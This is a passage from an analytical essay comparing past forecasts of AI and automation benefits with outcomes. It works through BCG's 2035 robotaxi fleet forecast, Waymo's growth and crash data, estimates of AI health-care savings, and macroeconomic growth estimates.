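### Speed and performance

These results suggest that optimists overestimated how fast driverless cars would spread and pessimists underestimated how well they would perform. Brooks fits this pattern. The limits he predicted on the spread of driverless taxis have mostly held, but in January 2025 he wrote that the promise of greater safety was "not holding up with real data". By then Waymo's researchers had already reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Brooks drew his examples from Cruise and an electric-car maker, and argued that driverless cars had covered too few miles for broad conclusions, which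 was reasonable for deaths but too sceptical for injuries.

The two errors may have a common cause. Waymo maps and tests each area before carrying passengers there, which slows its growth and keeps its cars off roads they might handle badly. Its low crash rate therefore applies only to the places it has chosen. IHS Markit's forecast would have required the industry to put a million cars on the road by 2025. If Waymo had put that many on the road by then, they might have crashed more often. Litman and Shladover were also right, in one sense, that performance would remain limited, since no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

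The pattern doesn't hold for medicine. Epic's sepsis model and electronic records both spread widely, but each use seems to have helped less than expected. Medicine also lacks a good pair of optimistic and pessimistic forecasts to compare, because critics such as the Congressional Budget Office explained why RAND's estimate of savings from electronic records was too high but didn't publish a total of their own.

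Automatic braking is another exception, because the Highway Loss Data Institute's forecast of its adoption for 2021 was too low. Adoption can therefore also outpace forecasts when carmakers already sell a feature and have agreed to make it standard. The robotaxi forecasts fit the pattern, but the evidence is limited to one pair of forecasts about adoption and one pair about safety.

### Forecasts of AI test scores

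Forecasters have instead underestimated AI's scores on tests. In a project that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13 per cent by mid-2022. It reached 50 per cent, a log error of −0.6. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median forecast for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among forecasters with strong records and 2030 among AI experts. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the lags were about −10 and −5 years.

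These results do not mean that forecasts of AI's benefits are now too low. A developer can raise a test score just by releasing a better model, but the benefits come only after people buy it, insure it and change how they work. Brooks argues that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, though his few examples, such as the operating system Linux, cannot establish a general rule.

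The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks experts about both capability and adoption. In 2025 its median expert expected driverless cars to provide about 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. If the same experts turn out to have underestimated AI's test scores, that won't show that 20 per cent was too low, because the number of trips also depends on how quickly companies can build cars, expand to new cities and lower fares.

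## Applying the record to a current benefit estimate

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2035, but a reader can take it apart in the same way as an old one:

1. Decide whether the claim is a potential benefit, a conditional forecast, an expected outcome or a target, and write down its quantity, place and date.
2. Split it into activity, adoption, effect per use and value.
3. Replace each assumed part with a measured one where a measurement exists.
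4. Widen the range for the remaining parts, using the errors of past forecasts of the same kind of part.
5. Add a lag, unless the wider range already allows for late adoption.
6. Name events in the next year or two that would show whether the forecast is on course.

### 350,000 American robotaxis by 2035

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published a forecast in January 2026 that suits this procedure. In *Here at Last*, Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026) expect about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035 in their base scenario, with 850,000 in China and 120,000 in Europe. They call a world fleet of 700,000 to 3 million "a realistic outcome", so the forecast describes what they expect to happen. It counts cars in use rather than sales.

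BCG's forecasts used to be much higher. In 2015 it forecast 12 million sales a year by 2035 and reported that 44 per cent of the American drivers it surveyed would consider buying a driverless car within ten years, according to Fortune's *12 million driverless cars to be on the road by 2035* (2015). In 2017 it forecast that shared self-driving electric cars could cover a quarter of American miles by 2030, and BCG's Justin Rose told METRO Magazine that the change would "be here faster than people realize". If each of the 350,000 robotaxis drives 50,000 miles a year, they will cover about 0.5 per cent of American miles in 2035, which is about a fiftieth of the share in the 2017 forecast, and five years later. BCG has therefore already made a large correction, and a reader who divided the new forecast by the error of the old ones would be correcting it twice.

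Waymo has about 4,000 cars, and Tesla, Zoox and smaller operators probably bring the American total to about 5,000. Counting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035:

required yearly growth = (350,000 ÷ 5,000)^(1 ÷ 9) − 1 ≈ 60%

In BCG's base case, the fleet doubles about every 18 months. Waymo's fleet has doubled about every 19 months since October 2020, so the base case roughly extends Waymo's past growth for another nine years. Over that period, a small change in the growth rate would greatly change the final size of the fleet.

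| Time to double | US robotaxis at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.6 million |
| 18 months | 320,000 |
| 24 months | 113,000 |
| 36 months | 40,000 |

Growth usually slows as a fleet gets larger, so the lower rows deserve more weight than the top one. The lower rows also allow for delay. On BCG's path, each year of lag divides the 2035 fleet by 1.6, so a five-year lag makes it about ten times smaller. Widening the range to 40,000 and then moving the date back by five years would count the delay twice.

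BCG's forecast depends heavily on operators expanding faster than they do now, which BCG expects to happen as mapping and preparation become more automatic. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that an operator needs up to two years and $15 million to $30 million to start service in a new American city, and then adds only 250 to 300 cars a year there. If 40 American cities shared the 350,000 cars equally, each would have 8,750 and would have to add nearly 1,000 a year from now on. Three or four operators in every city could do that at today's pace, but Waymo currently has few large competitors. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's two largest fleets, which are just over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles.

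Other forecasters differ more on the world than on the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) forecasts a world fleet of about 6 million, twice BCG's high scenario. But Goldman Sachs expects only $48 billion (12 per cent) of the $415 billion market to be American. If an American robotaxi earns at least as much as the average one, the United States would have at most about 700,000, twice BCG's base case. The World Economic Forum (2025) expected large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, and expected Europe to be cautious until at least 2030. Europe may move a little sooner, because Pony AI and Uber extended their partnership in August 2026 to more than 2,000 robotaxis there, starting in Zagreb (Counterpoint Research, *Robotaxis have proved they can drive*).

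### From robotaxis to prevented injuries

BCG did not forecast injuries, but its fleet can be combined with measured crash rates:

injury crashes prevented = cars × miles per car × (share replacing human driving × human rate − robotaxi rate)

The mileage per car is fairly well known. Waymo's California cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo had at least 2,100 cars there, so at that rate each car would average at most about 63,000 miles a year.

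The share of those miles that replaces human driving is less certain. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a rider. If a robotaxi replaces a trip in someone's own car, only the miles with a rider replace human driving, but if it replaces a ride-hailing trip, some of the empty miles do too, because a human driver would also have driven between fares. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect robotaxis to compete mainly with ride-hailing and taxis, which supports a share well above half.

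The estimate depends most on the human crash rate used for comparison. The high case uses Waymo's own comparison rate and gives a reduction of 82 per cent. The middle case leaves out San Francisco, which lowers the reduction to 73 per cent. The low case also drops the correction for unreported crashes, which lowers it to 60 per cent.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 350,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
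| Miles per car per year | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Share replacing human driving | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.77 |
| Robotaxi injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes prevented per year | 2,500 | 19,000 | 57,000 |

Each of these crashes injures at least one person, so avoiding them would prevent at least 2,500 to 57,000 injuries a year if BCG is right about the fleet. Road crashes injured 2.42 million Americans in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), so even the high figure is a little over 2 per cent of the total. If the fleet doubles every two years instead, the middle figure falls to about 6,000.

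The low case is small because empty driving cancels most of the benefit. At that human rate, the benefit would disappear if only 39 per cent of robotaxi miles replaced human driving. The whole table also assumes that a fleet 70 times larger, run by several companies on less familiar roads, will be as safe as Waymo's is now.

### Waymo's targets as live checks

Two of Waymo's plans will provide evidence long before 2035. In *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. According to Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026), it gave more than 400,000 a week in February. By October it gave a little over half a million. With less than four weeks left, it will almost certainly miss the target. If rides nationwide grow by 50 per cent a year, as they have in California, Waymo will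 reach a million in about mid-2028, a year and a half late. Its expansion into new cities could shorten that delay.

The other plan, which DiMauro and Stumpf reported in October, is for 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure fits the ride target closely, since 8,000 cars at today's rate of 18 rides a day each would provide a million a week. Reaching 20,000 on time would mean doubling the fleet every six months. Another 16,000 cars at $70,000 each would cost $1.1 billion, and Waymo has just borrowed $5 billion, so money for the cars is not the main obstacle. Adding them fast enough in each city is harder. Waymo serves 15 cities and lists 15 more as next, according to Hong. If it added 300 cars a year in each of the 30 from now on, it would gain about 10,500 in 14 months, short of the 16,000 it needs. Meeting the 2027 target would therefore suggest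 that BCG underestimated how fast an operator can grow within a city.

BCG's base case needs much less from 2027 than Waymo's plan does.

| Sign | On course for 350,000 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US robotaxis, end of 2027 | about 8,000 | about 5,000 |
| US robotaxis, end of 2030 | about 33,000 | – |
| Americans open to using one | about 60% by around 2030 | 30–35% |
| Waymo miles without a rider (California) | falling | 47.9%, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter |

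If Waymo has 8,000 cars in the United States by the end of 2027, the country will be on track for BCG's forecast, even though Waymo will have fallen 60 per cent short of its own plan of 20,000. If Waymo meets that plan, the fleet would then need to grow by only about 43 per cent a year to match the forecast.

Fleet size alone could mislead, because a company with enough money can put cars on the road before people want to ride in them. Waymo's pause in motorway driving ended in late July, so the share of empty miles should now become a clearer guide to whether demand is keeping up. Hubbard also reports that remote staff helped cars during 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so the need for staff per mile is not yet falling.

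Profits are another sign to watch. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles in 10 to 15 cities to cover its running costs. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. A year earlier it had lost $1.43 billion. The division also includes other businesses, so its loss is only a rough guide to Waymo's own. But if the division's loss is still growing once Waymo has 20,000 cars, the fall in costs that BCG expects will look doubtful.

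### $200 billion to $360 billion a year in health savings

In *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023), Nikhil Sahni, George Stein, Rodney Zemmel and David Cutler estimated that wider use of AI could save the United States 5 to 10 per cent of its health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. Cutler is a Harvard economist, and the other three had ties to McKinsey. The estimate covers only uses of existing technology that organisations could achieve within five years without reducing quality or access.

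The words "could" and "wider adoption" make this a conditional forecast. Its five-year period ends in about 2028, so it is too early to judge the result. Because the forecast is a percentage, it can also appear to grow as health spending rises, even without new evidence. Americans spent $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, and 5 to 10 per cent of that is $265 billion to $530 billion.

Sahni and colleagues attributed about $60 billion to $120 billion of the savings to hospitals, $80 billion to $110 billion to private insurers, and $20 billion to $60 billion to groups of doctors. Their examples include better use of operating theatres, earlier warning when patients deteriorate, and automatic processing of insurance claims. The calculation depends on a series of linked claims, some much better supported than others.

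| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| AI saves doctors time on notes | Randomised trials, with mixed results |
| AI cuts the work of reading some scans | A large randomised trial in breast screening |
| AI warnings prevent costly complications | Weak; Epic's sepsis model missed most cases |
| Insurers need fewer staff to process claims | Plausible, but mostly from individual companies |
| Most organisations adopt the tools within five years | Assumed |
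| Time saved becomes lower spending | Assumed, with some evidence against it |

Trials support only a small part of the total. In the more favourable trial of AI scribes, doctors saved time that would be worth $16.5 billion a year if every American doctor saved as much. If AI cut the work of reading all scans by 44 per cent, as it did in Sweden's mammography trial, that would add about $3 billion. The combined savings are about $20 billion, a tenth of the low end of the estimate. This figure is the value of doctors' time rather than a reduction in anyone's bill.

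Savings for insurers and hospitals can also cancel out. Suppose an insurer uses AI to reject $10 million of doubtful claims, and hospitals use it to document their patients' illnesses more fully and bill $10 million more. Each side can show that its software paid for itself, but the country has saved nothing and has also paid for two systems. Adding up what each organisation could save would therefore overstate the national benefit.

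The best available guide to past errors is McKinsey's review of its own estimate for big data, which found that American health care had captured 10 to 20 per cent of the potential value after five years. The same share of Sahni and colleagues' estimate would be $20 billion to $72 billion a year. The net saving by 2028 could even be negative if AI mainly helps hospitals bill more, as the Peterson Health Technology Institute's finding suggests.

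Good early signs that AI is reducing spending on care would be fewer paid staff hours per patient, lower administrative costs per insured person, and no rise in the average bill for similar visits. If the first two improve while bills rise, AI is saving work but the people who pay for care are not getting the money. The number of hospitals that have bought AI would be a poor sign, since they could all buy it without spending less.

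### Estimates for the whole economy

The same questions help with forecasts of economic growth. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise the world's yearly output by 7 per cent over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a rise of about 1 per cent for the United States.

Acemoglu published his parts, starting with productivity:

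gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu then allowed for extra investment, which raised the effect on output to about 1 per cent. He assumed that 23 per cent of the tasks AI could do would be worth automating within ten years, given the cost. That figure came from a study of computer vision, and he applied it to AI in general, although a language model usually costs much less to set up than a custom vision system. If all those tasks were worth automating, the productivity gain would be 2.9 per cent, and output would rise by 4 or 5 per cent. The assumption about adoption therefore accounts for most of the gap between his forecast and Goldman Sachs's. The two forecasts are also partly different kinds of claim, because Goldman Sachs assumed widespread adoption and Acemoglu tried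 to estimate how much there would be.

The 27 per cent saving in labour costs is an average from two experiments, one in customer support and one in writing. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) later reported in *Generative AI at Work* that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Savings across whole jobs have been smaller. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. They found that users of AI chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, with no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

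The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks, so they probably understate what today's systems save. But they show that, as in radiology, AI saves proportionally less across a whole job than on a single task. National productivity figures can't yet be used to determine how much AI saves, because investment, employment and the business cycle also affect them.

### Does the old record still apply?

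The forecasts with known outcomes are mostly about machines and software from before 2020, and today's AI differs in two ways. First, it spreads as software, so new users don't have to wait for a factory to build anything or for a company to map their street. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Second, it improves faster, and one model can do thousands of tasks, whereas hospitals in 2016 needed a separate program for almost every finding. On this view, a discount based on robotaxis is irrelevant to a chatbot.

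Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the opposing argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast and call AI transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capabilities will. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They do not treat this delay as permanent, and ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Lowering a hospital's costs is much closer to an open-ended task.

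Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cited Epic's sepsis model as an example of what can go wrong. The example supports their point about safety better than their point about speed, because hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it properly.

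Each argument fits some benefits better than others. A person who uses a chatbot to draft a letter or understand a diagnosis needs nobody's permission, can often spot a poor answer, and keeps the time saved. For such uses, low adoption is no longer the main risk to a forecast, and the old errors in driverless-car forecasts have little relevance. The effect per user is still uncertain, since a billion users may include many who ask one question a month.

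Robotaxis, new drugs and lower hospital bills fit Kapoor and colleagues' argument better. They depend on vehicles, trials, licences or payment rules, and better AI removes only some of these limits. Waymo's crash rate was already low when its fleet was much smaller, so better driving software alone would not have put many more cars on the road. Better AI could still help indirectly. BCG expects the cost of entering a city to fall by about half over ten years, partly because of better digital tools.

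Some uses, such as AI scribes, fall in between. Scribes spread as software, so a forecast of their benefits needs little correction for adoption, but it needs a large correction for how much value they provide.

### Why a fixed discount would mislead

The table applies several past forecasting errors to BCG's base case, using the middle assumptions about injuries. It does not reduce the record to one rule, such as dividing every AI forecast by ten.

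| Correction | US robotaxis in 2035 | Injury crashes prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 3.6 (automatic braking in 2021) | 1.26 million | 68,000 |
| None | 350,000 | 19,000 |
| Divide by 3 | 117,000 | 6,300 |
| Divide by 10 | 35,000 | 1,900 |
| Divide by 29 (IHS, 2014) | 12,000 | 650 |
| Divide by 125 (IHS Markit, 2018) | 2,800 | 150 |

The answer varies by a factor of 450, depending on which past forecast the reader uses. The last row implies fewer robotaxis in 2035 than Waymo has today, so the industry would have to shrink. IHS Markit made its error when forecasters had to guess when the first fleets would appear and how large they would be. BCG could start from a fleet already carrying passengers, which removes one source of error, but growth could still slow.

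The factors of 29 and 125 also come from the same forecaster, writing about the same product and year, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Dividing a forecast by 3 or 10 is a reasonable way to test how much a decision depends on it, but the record is too small to show that either number is right. If a city would build the same charging stations for 35,000 robotaxis nationwide as for 350,000, it does not need to know how much to discount the forecast within that range.

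A discount works even less well for health savings, because it only makes the forecast saving smaller and can't allow for the possibility that AI makes health care more expensive. Capturing 10 per cent of Sahni and colleagues' estimate would save the United States $20 billion to $36 billion a year, and capturing 50 per cent would save $100 billion to $180 billion.
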